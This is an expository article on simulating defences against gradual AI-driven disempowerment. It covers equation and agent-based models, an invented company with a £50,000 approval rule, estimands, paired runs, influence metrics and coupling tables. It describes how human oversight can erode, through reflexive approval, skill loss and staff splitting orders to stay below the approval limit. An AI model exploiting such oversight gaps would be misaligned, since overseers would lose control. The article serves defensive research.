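# Testing Defences Against AI-Driven Disempowerment in Simulation: Design, Validation and Limits

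## What AI-driven disempowerment is and how a simulation tests a defence against it

AI-driven disempowerment is a lasting loss of people's ability to shape, contest and reverse decisions that matter to them, as those decisions pass to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It could happen inside one firm, whose managers no longer understand what their software buys and sells, or across a whole society. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people can delegate a great deal and still keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the AI system and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent when people have no realistic way to reverse it, and under the paper's definition this can happen to a population that is alive and prosperous.

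A defence is a rule, institution or technical measure meant to prevent, slow or reverse this loss. Examples include a duty to keep humans in charge of certain decisions and a tax on AI revenues that pays for human work. Some researchers test defences in simulations because nobody can try one on a whole society for thirty years and then go back and try the alternative.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

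Writing on catastrophic AI risk has mostly dealt with misuse or a sudden takeover by AI systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route to catastrophe that involves no machine revolt and no abrupt jump in AI capabilities. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well today both because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human labour, thought and consent. AI that replaces people weakens this dependence, and people's deliberate steering weakens with it.

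The economy is the easiest case to follow. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century. Firms pay people, who spend the money on things they want, so production follows human wants without anyone planning it. If AI does the work, money no longer goes mainly to workers, and they also lose influence as customers.

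States also depend on people. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and productive, and its police and soldiers are people who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues' closest real comparison is the rentier state, which draws its income from oil or another external source and can give its citizens less attention. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would be in the same position, possibly with an automated police force as well. Their case about culture is more speculative. They argue that harmful ideologies have always needed living people to carry them, which limited the damage, and that this limit would weaken once AI systems could create and spread ideas themselves.

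Competition is one reason people might not notice and stop AI-driven disempowerment. A company that keeps strict human oversight may lose business to one that does not, and states face the same pressure from their rivals. Another reason is coupling, in which trouble in one system speeds up trouble in another. For example, if the state supports citizens who can no longer earn, it protects their income but also gains leverage over them.

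This argument rests on incentives and analogies, with few measurements of the process itself. The figures on spending and wages show that human labour matters now, but not how fast human influence would decline if that labour stopped mattering, or whether some influence would remain. Rentier states are an imperfect guide because people still staff them. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that we have never seen these systems run without human participation. Anyone simulating the process therefore has to supply rates and thresholds that their argument does not specify.

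### The objection that people fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment on sociological grounds. He argues that they assume uninterrupted AI progress and include only feedback that makes risks worse, so that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. As counterexamples, he cites the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–1812, the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America screenwriters who struck in 2023 partly over the use of AI. People also react to what they expect a technology to do, so a backlash can arrive well before the technology does. Since the United States, the European Union and China have different institutions, AI would spread through them at different speeds. Jedlička concludes that researchers should model AI futures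 as branching paths.

Some of this criticism is slightly unfair to *Gradual Disempowerment*. The most explicit assumption of "no external disruptions" that Jedlička cites comes from a different work, a model of self-improving AI by Ishizaki and Sugiyama. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and argue that it might fail because competition removes those who hold out and AI policing could stop unrest early. But Jedlička is right that they treat open conflict only in passing. His own examples only partly support his case, since he grants that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also concedes that events could follow the gradual path for an extended period before unrest interrupted it.

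Because of this dispute, the designer of a test has to vary the strength of the social response. A simulation in which nobody can strike, vote a government out or switch a system off has disempowerment built into its assumptions, and any defence that works through public resistance will look useless in it. If resistance always succeeds in the model, every defence will look unnecessary.

### Why researchers simulate defences

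The most serious reason not to wait for evidence is that waiting could be a mistake nobody can correct. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study from the research institute RAND, report that several theories point to a threshold past which people may no longer have the skills, institutions and political standing needed to take decisions back. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes one way to reach it, in which delegation wears down human capacity until people can no longer contest the delegation. Moon and Boudreaux add that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a similar worry about armed forces, where small losses of control might go unnoticed until humans have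 already ceded authority.

Researchers also have no completed case to study, because no society has yet lost its influence to AI and then either recovered or failed to recover. Economists studying how recessions end, by contrast, can compare many past recessions.

A third difficulty is that the thing under test changes during use. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) analyses an AI system that can only give advice. Its power over a user grows as fast as the user stops second-guessing it, so a safety check on launch day doesn't measure the power it will have later. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, notes that firms also adapt by restructuring their systems to stay below regulatory thresholds, and recommends testing policies against such responses before governments adopt them. A simulation can run through years of these changes in an afternoon.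 It can also explore conditions that would be wrong to impose on real people, such as prolonged loss of skill.

None of this makes a simulation good evidence. A model shows what follows from its assumptions. Before building anything, the designer of a particular test should decide how much more can be concluded from it.

### Three kinds of simulator

An equation model tracks a few aggregate quantities by fixed mathematical rules. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a small one, in which AI takes over tasks until the share that only humans can do reaches zero at a set date. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Models like this need little computing power, and readers can inspect every assumption. Their weakness is that they don't represent individual firms, so they can show firms evading a rule only if the modeller has written evasion into the equations.

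An agent-based model simulates many individual actors, whose interactions produce the overall result. In traditional versions, each actor follows fixed rules. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) uses an agent-based model to test a question directly relevant to disempowerment, which is whether people and AI can perform strongly together in the short term while the people's own skill declines. The simulated people face a stream of random tasks, decide each time whether to rely on an AI, and gain or lose skill as a result. The model is intended as a stylised testbed, not a realistic account of human psychology, so its rates of skill loss are not estimates of real ones.

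The newest kind replaces the fixed rules with a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. The program describes an actor's situation to the model, which returns a choice in ordinary words. Such actors can bargain, persuade one another and find loopholes that no programmer thought of, which makes them attractive for studying how people will get round a rule. However, nobody can directly see why an actor chose as it did. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) locates the decision mechanism inside opaque model weights. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026) reports that behaviour can depend on the wording of prompts, the personas, the memory and the choice of language model, so a defence might succeed because of a phrase in a prompt.

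People can also play the roles in tabletop exercises and war games. These use real human judgement but are too slow to repeat hundreds of times.

### One defence, from start to finish

One realistic candidate for a defence is a rule that a human must approve every large decision. Kulveit and colleagues include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among their proposals, and Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes domains. Weaker versions already exist. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Operator, an AI agent, asks the user for confirmation before taking actions with real-world consequences. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes designs that bring in a human above a certain value.

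A simulation might model a company whose AI system orders supplies, with a rule that an employee must approve any purchase over £50,000. The test's designer first chooses what to measure. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring whether overseers detect problems, how well they intervene and how long they take, because the presence of an approval step reveals little. Counting signatures would be easy, but misleading for the same reason. Two useful measures here are the delegated share (the fraction of decisions made without human deliberation) and review skill (people's ability to notice and correct a wrong AI decision).

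Next the designer builds the company, including the ways the rule could fail. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that AI can produce more output than people have time to review, that repeated requests can lead reviewers to approve by reflex, and that reviewers can come to trust the system too much and eventually lose the skills to check it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds early evidence from AI coding systems that quick, low-effort thinking dominates. The simulated managers should also be able to evade the rule by splitting one large order into several small ones, because Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the greater the incentive to get round it.

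Then the designer runs the model with the rule and without it, keeping everything else the same. In an imaginary example, the AI system makes 100 large purchases a month, and without the rule the delegated share is 100%. The rule is meant to cut this to zero, but in the simulation managers split 30 of the purchases into small orders that need no approval. The other 70 reach the reviewers, who have time to think about only 40 and approve the rest without thought. People have deliberated over 40 of the 100 purchases, so the delegated share is 60%. If the company grows to 200 large purchases a month with the same reviewers, the share rises to 80%, even though the rule has not changed and every form may still have a signature. One pair of runs is weak evidence, so the designer repeats the comparison many times with different random events and assumptions.

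Four further terms describe what stands between this result and a decision in the real world.

Verification means checking that the code does what its designers intended. For example, a test might check that a purchase of £50,001 goes to a reviewer, or that the delegated share rises to 100% when reviewers have no time. A model can pass all such checks without resembling any real company.

Calibration is choosing the model's parameters so that its output agrees with data. Office records might show how many orders a reviewer can properly read in a month, and studies of actual AI use, such as the analysis of real conversations in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), might inform how readily people defer. *Model Capacity Frontier* points out that calibration assumes the model's structure is adequate. In the imaginary company, if the only figure available is the delegated share of 60%, models with and without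 order-splitting can both fit it with reviewers who can read 40 purchases out of 100. If hiring doubles the reviewers' capacity to 80, the model without splitting predicts that the delegated share will fall to 20%, while the model with splitting predicts 30%, because only 70 purchases ever reach a reviewer.

Validation means checking a model, for a stated use, against data not used to build or calibrate it. For example, the designer might calibrate the model on one year's records, then compare its predictions with records from the following year, when the company halved the approval limit. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) distinguishes validation, which checks that the designer has built the right model, from verification, which checks that the model has been built correctly. UK government guidance, *Quality assuring analysis*, applies both checks to anything that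 could loosely be called a model, including back-of-the-napkin calculations.

Published simulations use these words inconsistently, so a reader has to look at what the researchers did. *POSIM* (2026), a simulator of opinion on social media, uses "calibration" for all three levels of its evaluation, including the final comparison with real data. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) sorts validation into five types, which range from a judgement that the behaviour looks human to comparison with data from real people. One of the five is internal consistency, which would not count as validation under the definition above. Judgements of plausibility are particularly suspect with language-model agents, because language models produce plausible text whether or not the simulation is right.

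Transport means applying a causal conclusion from one setting to another. Suppose the model passes validation for the company, and a hospital wants to use the same rule for treatments that an AI system recommends. The hospital can't assume it would get the same 40-point reduction. The rule has one advantage there, because nobody can split an operation into small orders. But doctors may review differently from purchasing staff, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research in which dermatologists' accuracy fell when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Reviewers' time might well limit the rule in the hospital too, but estimating by how much would require the hospital's own data.

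## Deciding what the test is meant to show

Suppose the simulation of the purchasing company is finished and the approval rule seems to help. The designer could report that such a rule can prevent a loss of human control, that it works better than some alternative, or that it will keep people in charge until 2040. These claims need very different evidence. A simulation built for a modest claim usually can't support a bolder one, so the designer has to pick the claim before building anything.

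### Five claims, from possible to predicted

The weakest claim is that a failure is possible under stated assumptions. One run in which the failure happens is enough to support it, provided that the code has passed verification and the designer lists the assumptions. Such a run can be useful because it counters the view that the rule makes failure impossible, but it doesn't show how likely failure is. Language-model agents cause the fewest problems for this kind of claim. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, suggest asking whether the research question would still have an answer if every agent behaved like the population average. Questions about whether a system can reach some state often meet this condition.

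A stronger claim is that a named mechanism produces the failure, for example that staff miss bad orders because they have stopped practising. To support it, the designer switches the mechanism off, checks whether the failures go away, and looks at what the agents did between the change and the outcome. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, show why the last step matters. They simulated a racially mixed block of households, gave every household's description an extra sentence about attitudes, and compared each run with a matched run without the sentence. In one version, the sentence said that getting to know new neighbours left the family thinking better of them. This should have increased contact and so narrowed the gap between white and Black households' departure rates. Instead, the households directed 34% of their main actions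 at neighbours, against 43% without the sentence, and the gap hardly moved. A reader who looked only at the gap might have concluded that contact doesn't help, but the simulation had never produced the extra contact.

The next claim a test might support is that defence A beats defence B across the assumptions tried. Both defences have to start from the same situations and face the same range of assumptions, including those that should suit each of them badly. The designer also has to define "beats". In the same study, a sentence expressing prejudice widened the departure gap by 4.3 percentage points on average, and one expressing dislike of being in a minority widened it by 3.6. Liu and colleagues nevertheless ranked the second higher, because its effect varied less between language models and prompt wordings. For a defence against an irreversible loss, the worst result may matter more than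 the average or the consistency.

A simulation can often compare defences more reliably than it can estimate the size of their effects. If it exaggerates the effects of two defences by half, the better one still ranks first. Liu and colleagues found something similar in a simulated game about contributing to a shared fund. When they redrew samples from their 268 combinations of model and wording, the same sentence ranked first in every sample of eight or more combinations. But with samples of 40, their conclusions about each sentence's effect agreed with the full data only 80.4% of the time.

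A claim that the defence has an effect of a given size, such as 15 percentage points fewer failures, therefore needs more evidence. If the claim is about real companies, the designer needs evidence that the simulation reproduces the measured effect of some comparable intervention. Realistic output isn't a substitute. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) reports that realism and accurate effects are only weakly related, and that making a simulation more realistic can make its estimated effects worse. One cause is that language models exaggerate how closely attitudes and behaviour go together. *Bias Cascade* (2026) proposes judging simulations by the effects of interventions, above all by whether the effects go in the right direction. That is a sensible test, but passing it would support only the claim that the defence helps, not an estimate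 of how much.

Wu and colleagues also warn that simulated people can vary less than real ones. In a number-guessing game, GPT-4 matched people's most popular guesses but rarely made the unusual ones. Of the 21 simulation studies they reviewed, 14 compared the results with human data. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the spread, and most of those nine found less variety than among people. The studies used models that are now old, although low variety appeared in GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama. Where variety is too low, Wu and colleagues recommend claiming only qualitative patterns in the group's behaviour, as 18 of the 21 studies did. This is a serious restriction for work on disempowerment, because how widely people differ in their willingness to object can determine whether an organisation tips into dependence. An office with no unusually stubborn employee may tip all at once.

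The boldest claim is that something will happen in the world by a given date. It needs everything above, plus forecasts of AI progress, adoption and public reaction, and a record of how accurate earlier projections were. Reproducing past events is weak evidence that a simulation can forecast, because its language model may have been trained on accounts of those events. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* gives results that could be mistaken for forecasts. It compares packages of reforms by "time to irreversibility" in years, assuming that institutions lose 8% of their capacity annually. One of the studies it cites for this rate found a skill loss of 10–15% a month, and 10% a month compounds to about 72% a year. The paper varies the rate only between 3% and 15% a year. Its ranking of the reforms might hold if the loss were much faster, but the years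 should not be used as forecasts.

### Writing the estimand

An estimand is the exact quantity a test is meant to estimate. It should specify the outcome, the comparison, the time horizon and the population. The question "Does the approval rule work?" leaves these open, so two careful people could answer it differently from the same runs.

In the purchasing company, the outcome could come from a test in which staff examine 20 of the AI system's purchase recommendations without its help. Ten of the recommendations are wrong, and the company counts as a failure if staff find fewer than five of them in month 36 and again in month 48. The test is repeated because disempowerment is a lasting loss, which one bad month would not show. The comparison is the same company with no approval rule, and the horizon is four years. The population is simulated companies with 50 to 500 employees whose reviewers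 can properly read between 20 and 80 purchases a month. The estimand is then how much the £50,000 rule reduces the percentage of these companies that fail within four years, compared with no rule.

Changing any part can change the answer. A rule that works for two years may fail by year six if purchases keep growing. If most companies already check some orders, comparing the rule with no rule overstates its benefit, so the designer should compare it with current practice. If language models play the employees, the population includes the models and the wording of the prompts. Liu and colleagues found that describing the same dislike of unfairness in different words could raise contributions or lower them.

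### Running each company twice

A real company has only one history, but a simulated one can have two. In a paired run, the designer starts the same company from the same state with and without the rule, and gives both versions the same luck, so that the same supplier goes bankrupt in the same month. Pairing also makes the estimate more precise:

variance of the average difference = (variance with the rule + variance without it − 2 × covariance) ÷ number of pairs

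If companies with bad luck tend to fail in both versions, the covariance is positive and the uncertainty shrinks.

Most programmers try to give both versions the same luck by starting both runs from the same seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random numbers the program will use. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, use a model of an infection to show how this goes wrong. Without a vaccine, person 1 falls ill, and the program uses the next random number to determine when the symptoms begin. With the vaccine, person 1 stays well, so the program instead uses that number to determine whether person 2 falls ill. Person 2's outcome can therefore change even though nothing in the model connects the two people. An approval rule would cause the same problem in the company simulation, because each review would use random numbers and change which numbers all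 later events receive. According to *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024), most agent-based simulations in epidemiology draw from a single sequence.

Buffalo and colleagues recommend computing each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "purchase 41, month 7". The designer still has to decide which events count as the same, because software cannot. For example, if the rule sends a purchase to a different reviewer, the designer must decide whether the random number belongs to the purchase or to the reviewer. A dummy rule that adds a review step but changes no decision can then test the setup. If it changes any result, the runs are not using the same random numbers for the same events. Averages over many runs are still correct in that case, but statements about what would have happened to a particular company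 are not.

Language-model agents add their own randomness because the program draws each word from a set of probabilities. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a way to reuse the same draws after changing the prompt. If "approve" was drawn with a 60% chance and the new prompt raises that chance to 70%, "approve" is drawn again. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) similarly shares draws between different models. Sharing draws probably helps less in long conversations, because once two texts diverge, the tenth word of one has little to do with the tenth word of the other.

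A more serious problem remains even if both runs have exactly the same luck. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) points out that a prompt never fully specifies a person, and that mentioning the intervention can change how the model fills in the rest. A model told that a manager works under a strict approval rule may simulate a more cautious manager. The difference between the runs would then combine the effect of the rule with the effect of having a different manager. Designers can look for this by measuring things the rule could not have affected, such as the managers' attitudes before it took effect.

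### An example with 100 companies

If 60 of 100 simulated companies fail without the rule and 45 of 100 fail with it, the estimated effect is a reduction of 15 percentage points. If the two sets of runs are independent, the standard error is the square root of (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 100, or 7.0 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 29 points, so the rule might do almost nothing, nearly halve the failures, or have an effect somewhere in between.

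With properly paired runs, the designer can also see what happened to each company:

| | Fails with the rule | Survives with the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails without the rule | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Survives without the rule | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The rule saved 20 companies and ruined five, perhaps because reviewers with too many forms began approving everything by reflex. The effect is still 15 points, but the standard error falls to 4.8 and the interval narrows to about 6 to 24 points. This interval accounts only for chance within the model, so running a million companies would make it tiny even if the model's assumptions were wrong.

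Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Causal*, propose two further numbers for simulated online communities, which they take from research on the causes of weather and climate events. Applied to the company, both treat the absence of the rule as the possible cause of failure. The probability of necessity concerns companies that failed without the rule, and is the chance that they would have survived with it:

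1 − (failure rate with the rule ÷ failure rate without it) = 1 − 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.25

The probability of sufficiency concerns companies that survived with the rule, and is the chance that they would have failed without it:

1 − (survival rate without the rule ÷ survival rate with it) = 1 − 0.40 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.27

Both formulas assume exogeneity and monotonicity. Exogeneity means that whether a company gets the rule does not depend on how the company is doing. Goyal and colleagues say a simulation guarantees this because the researcher assigns the intervention, but prompts that change the people weaken the guarantee. Monotonicity means that the rule never causes a failure, which is false here because the rule ruined five companies. Counting directly from the table gives 20 ÷ 60 = 0.33 for necessity and 20 ÷ 55 = 0.36 for sufficiency, so the formulas' values were too low. Goyal and colleagues note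 that without monotonicity the formulas give only lower bounds, and that the violations are worth studying.

They recommend the probability of necessity for diagnosing a particular incident and the probability of sufficiency for choosing a policy. The second recommendation is doubtful for defences. Imagine a rule that prevents every failure in a world where only 5% of companies would otherwise have failed. If the designer treats the absence of the rule as the cause and failure as the outcome, the probability of sufficiency is only 0.05, because most companies would have survived without the rule. The probability of necessity is 1. Someone choosing a defence mainly wants to know what fraction of failures it would prevent, which here is the probability of necessity. The two numbers swap if the designer treats the rule as the cause and survival as the outcome, so a report should always state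 which cause and outcome it used.

### Measuring human influence

All of this depends on an outcome measure that tracks people's influence. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, a proposal for measuring how well countries could withstand harm from AI, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) define the concept before choosing its indicators. Here the concept is people's ability to shape, contest and reverse decisions. The main trap is the one Sienicki and Sienicki describe, where people keep formal authority after losing effective influence.

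The delegated share is the easiest measure to compute, but it can stay steady while reviewers stop understanding what they approve. Suppose the company's reviewers still spend twenty minutes on each of 40 purchases, but can no longer judge the technical specifications and rely on a summary written by the AI system. The delegated share stays at 60% because they are still deliberating, yet they would approve a bad order as readily as a good one. The measure also gives every decision equal weight, even if people debate office furniture at length while the AI system chooses the main supplier.

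The number of successful challenges to AI decisions is a closer measure of people's ability to contest them, but it can fall because the AI system makes fewer mistakes or because people have given up looking. The success rate can also mislead, because if staff dispute only the most obvious errors, nine in ten challenges may succeed while hundreds of subtler errors go unchallenged. In a simulation, the designer can avoid these problems by planting known errors and counting how many of them people find and correct.

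The time needed to reverse a decision can look short because the AI system does the reversing. Staff might cancel a contract in five minutes with its help but be unable to cancel it alone. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) identifies the same weakness in measures of which outcomes remain reachable. An assistant can reduce the influence of a person's own actions without changing these measures, if other agents keep every outcome available. The test should therefore time reversals when the AI system is unavailable or recommends against them. It should also include reversals that people wanted but abandoned, or the average will cover only the easy ones.

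The most direct check on people's skill is to test how they perform without the AI. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* proposes doing this regularly and dividing the change in people's scores by the time between tests. A negative result means that they are getting worse at working without AI, which can happen while people and AI together perform better than ever. But these tests don't measure whether people have the authority to act on what they find. A purchasing officer could find all ten errors in the test and have no right to stop a single order. The 100-company example uses performance without AI as its outcome, so it would miss that failure. The paper also concludes that no single metric is enough.

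More general measures of power have gaps too. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* requires, among other things, that a measure distinguish steering from luck, since people have no influence if they receive good things whatever they do. An established measure called empowerment captures how strongly a person's actions affect future states, but not whether the person can get what they want. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead defines power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals. This definition leaves out people's ability to influence what others can attain, a large omission for anyone simulating elections or strikes.

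The distinction between steering and luck suggests a simple experiment. The designer can run the same company twice and change only what the staff want, for instance by making them prefer local suppliers in the second run. If the purchases stay the same, the staff have no influence over them, even if they sign the forms.

### What to fix before the first run

With four measures and any number of thresholds, a designer who looks at the results first can nearly always find a combination under which the defence counts as working. The designer should therefore choose one main outcome and justify its failure threshold on grounds from outside the simulation. In the company, "fewer than five of ten errors" might be the point at which undetected bad orders would cost more than the firm could absorb. In a trial assessment of Australia, Gandhi and colleagues could not easily tell whether the country's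 results were adequate, because they had neither a defined ideal nor scores from other countries. Goyal and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of thresholds, which is good practice if the main threshold was written down beforehand.

The designer also has to write down what result would mean the defence has failed. Suppose the company considers the approval rule worth using only if it cuts failures by at least 10 percentage points. The rule fails the test if the whole 95% interval lies below 10 and passes if the whole interval lies above 10. Any other result is undecided. The paired result of 6 to 24 points is therefore undecided, although many reports would present it as a success because it excludes zero. With 400 pairs in the same proportions, the interval would be about 10.3 to 19.7, and the rule would just pass. The same document should also set a limit on harm, for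 example that the rule must not ruin more than one company for every five it saves. The rule in the example would exceed that limit, because it ruins one for every four it saves.

The simulation must also allow the defence either to pass or to fail. If only 5 of 100 companies failed without the rule, no defence could achieve a 10-point reduction. Liu and colleagues adjusted their simulated worlds until the outcome had room to move in both directions. They did this before running any of the sentences they wanted to test, so they could not tune a world to favour one of them. After a disappointing result, the designer may have good reasons to change the model, perhaps because the managers split orders more often than real managers would. But the runs that follow are a new test and need their own thresholds, written down before anyone sees the results.

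## Designing scenarios in which several failures feed each other

A paired run compares a company with and without a defence, but the designer still has to choose which failures the company faces. Compulsory practice may have no effect on how much staff delegate if they lose skill and nothing else changes, but it could matter a great deal if unskilled staff also delegate more. The designer therefore needs a scenario suite, a planned set of simulated situations for testing and comparing every defence. Some should include several failures that speed each other up.

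Testing failures one at a time can miss the worst cases. Paz gives an example from research on engineering students. A teachers' strike delays teaching, and under a rigid curriculum a student who misses one course may have to postpone all the courses that build on it. Students who can't absorb the disruption drop out, so the combination turns a temporary delay into a permanent loss. Someone who studied only universities with flexible curricula could conclude that strikes do little lasting harm.

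### From pathways to measurable states

The designer starts by listing the pathways by which people could lose influence. For the purchasing company, these might be the handover of decisions, the loss of skill and cuts in staff training. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) breaks each pathway into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For gradual loss of control, these are AI systems with general capabilities, the displacement of human labour, and people's loss of autonomy. Writing out a pathway this way exposes missing steps. However, Chin acknowledges that each pathway covers only one scenario and comes without probabilities or severities. A simulation needs a number at every step.

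Each pathway therefore has a state, measured by a quantity that can rise or fall over time. For whole societies, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the amount of unsupervised AI spending, and the share of widely consumed culture created by people. For politics, they suggest the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand the law. This measure is weak on its own, since tax law was hard to read long before AI.

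In a simulation, a composite score can hide changes that affect other pathways. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes an index of human influence over culture, calculated as a weighted sum of four parts: who produces cultural works, who selects what reaches an audience, how far people take part in culture with other people, and how diverse the results are. If people produce less but select more, the index may not change, even though the two shifts would affect other pathways differently. Musicians' incomes, for instance, depend on who makes the music. The designer should therefore keep the parts as separate states. Sahoo also treats them separately when defining what triggers a regulatory review.

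### The coupling table

The designer records the couplings, including any that slow a pathway down, in a table with the same states down the side and across the top. To fill a cell, the designer asks what tends to happen to the state at the top when the state on the left rises. For the purchasing company, a first attempt could look like this:

| When this rises | Delegated share | Review skill | Training budget | AI errors that staff notice |
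|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated share | – | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| Review skill | Falls | – | No link | Rises |
| Training budget | No link | Rises | – | No link |
| AI errors that staff notice | Falls | No link | No link | – |

The loops are chains of cells that lead back to where they started. More delegation lowers review skill, and lower skill leads to more delegation, so this loop reinforces itself, as does a longer one through the training budget. But more delegation also gives staff more AI errors to notice, and noticing them makes staff delegate less, so this loop dampens the trend. A loop reinforces any change if it has an even number of "falls" cells and counteracts it if the number is odd. The damping could fail because, as the table also shows, staff with less skill notice fewer errors.

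Cross-impact balance analysis, an established technique, uses a more detailed table. As the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* explains, analysts give each system a few possible conditions and score how strongly each condition promotes or inhibits the conditions of every other system. The possible conditions for global governance, for example, might be minimal engagement, rival blocs, multilateral cooperation or something stronger. Software then tests every combination and finds those whose conditions support one another. The institute, which studies interacting global crises, uses ten systems with three to five conditions each, which gives between 59,049 and about 9.8 million combinations.

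This technique is good at finding where a system could settle. It is less suited to estimating how fast people lose influence or whether a defence would let them keep it for ten more years, for which the designer needs equations or simulated actors. The table is still the right place to start, because the designer has to consider every pair of states to fill it in, including pairs that nobody had thought to connect.

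### Giving a reason for every link

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each link in a pathway needs its own empirical or theoretical argument. They also argue that feedback is not necessarily destabilising, and that even reinforcing effects can stay within bounds. For every link, the designer should record its direction, strength, delay and supporting evidence. The designer should also give a reason for omitting a link, since doing so claims that one failure does not directly affect another.

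Published research supports the direction of several links in the company's table. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) review work from healthcare, journalism, defence and other fields. They report that people often lose skill after long use of automation, that workers can gradually lose confidence in their own expertise and rely more on AI, and that users may reject an accurate system after seeing it fail once. For the link to the training budget, Kulveit and colleagues argue that when firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to invest in human skill at it, which makes the takeover more likely.

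None of this shows how strong the links are. Ahmed and colleagues describe the interactions in a conceptual model, which they offer as a basis for later empirical work. Another of their findings casts doubt on the table. People find it hard to judge the limits of their own expertise, so staff whose skill is fading might stay confident and keep making decisions themselves. Low skill would then increase delegation less than the table suggests, although the decisions would be worse.

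A correlation in the data is not enough to justify a direct link. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009) gives the example of two people, Tom and Ray, whose opinions are correlated although neither influences the other directly. In the company, the training budget might fall while delegation rises because a new finance director wants both to cut costs and to use more software. A defence that protected the training budget would then have no direct effect on delegation.

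Links can also change with context. *Exploratory Modelling of Multi-System Transformation Pathways from Real-World Data* (2026) infers the direction of links from data and finds that innovation and wellbeing can reinforce each other, while stress can undermine productive capacity. It treats these links as tendencies whose effects depend on institutions, so authoritarian and cooperative responses to a crisis differ in their feedback as well as their starting conditions. For the company, one scenario might have a union strong enough to insist on training and another might have no union, so several cells would hold different numbers in the two scenarios.

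The length of a simulation's time step affects which failures it can show. Chin cites the 2010 Flash Crash, in which US share prices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, after automated trading had been spreading for years. A model with yearly steps could represent that spread but would miss the crash.

If the strength of a link is uncertain, the designer can vary it between runs. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) records a confidence level for each judgement, samples a new table of judgements for each run and adds shocks. Comparing the runs shows which conclusions hold when judgements about the links differ. This can't make up for missing evidence, particularly when AI simulates the experts, as it does in that study.

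The table also needs rows for defences, because they can have side effects. Ahmed and colleagues describe how detailed explanations of AI advice, which should help people to check it, can overload them and make them more likely to accept it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that giving citizens more power over the state, which would help to keep it responsive, would also leave it more exposed to harmful changes in culture.

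### An invented example with two equations

The reinforcing loop between delegation and skill is simple enough to calculate by hand. All the numbers in this example are invented. Review skill S starts at 1 and the delegated share D at 0.4. Both equations use the previous year's values:

new S = S × (1 − 0.15 × D)

new D = D + (0.05 + k × (1 − S)) × (1 − D)

The 0.15 means that staff who delegated everything would lose 15% of their skill each year. The 0.05 means that staff hand over 5% of their remaining decisions each year regardless of skill, perhaps because the AI system is cheap. The coupling strength k determines how much lost skill adds to this. If k is 0, skill declines but has no effect on delegation. With k = 0.5 and no defence, the first two years are:

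Year 1: S = 1 × (1 − 0.15 × 0.4) = 0.94, and D = 0.4 + (0.05 + 0.5 × 0) × 0.6 = 0.43

Year 2: S = 0.94 × (1 − 0.15 × 0.43) = 0.879, and D = 0.43 + (0.05 + 0.5 × 0.06) × 0.57 = 0.476

The coupling does not affect D in the first year because staff have not yet lost any skill. In the second year they have lost 6% of their skill, which raises the handover rate from 5% to 8%.

Defence A, compulsory practice without the AI system, halves the 0.15. Defence B, an approval rule, halves the 0.05. After five years, the delegated share is:

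| Defence | Without coupling (k = 0) | With coupling (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.536 | 0.669 |
| A, compulsory practice | 0.536 | 0.608 |
| B, approval rule | 0.471 | 0.616 |
| A and B | 0.471 | 0.549 |

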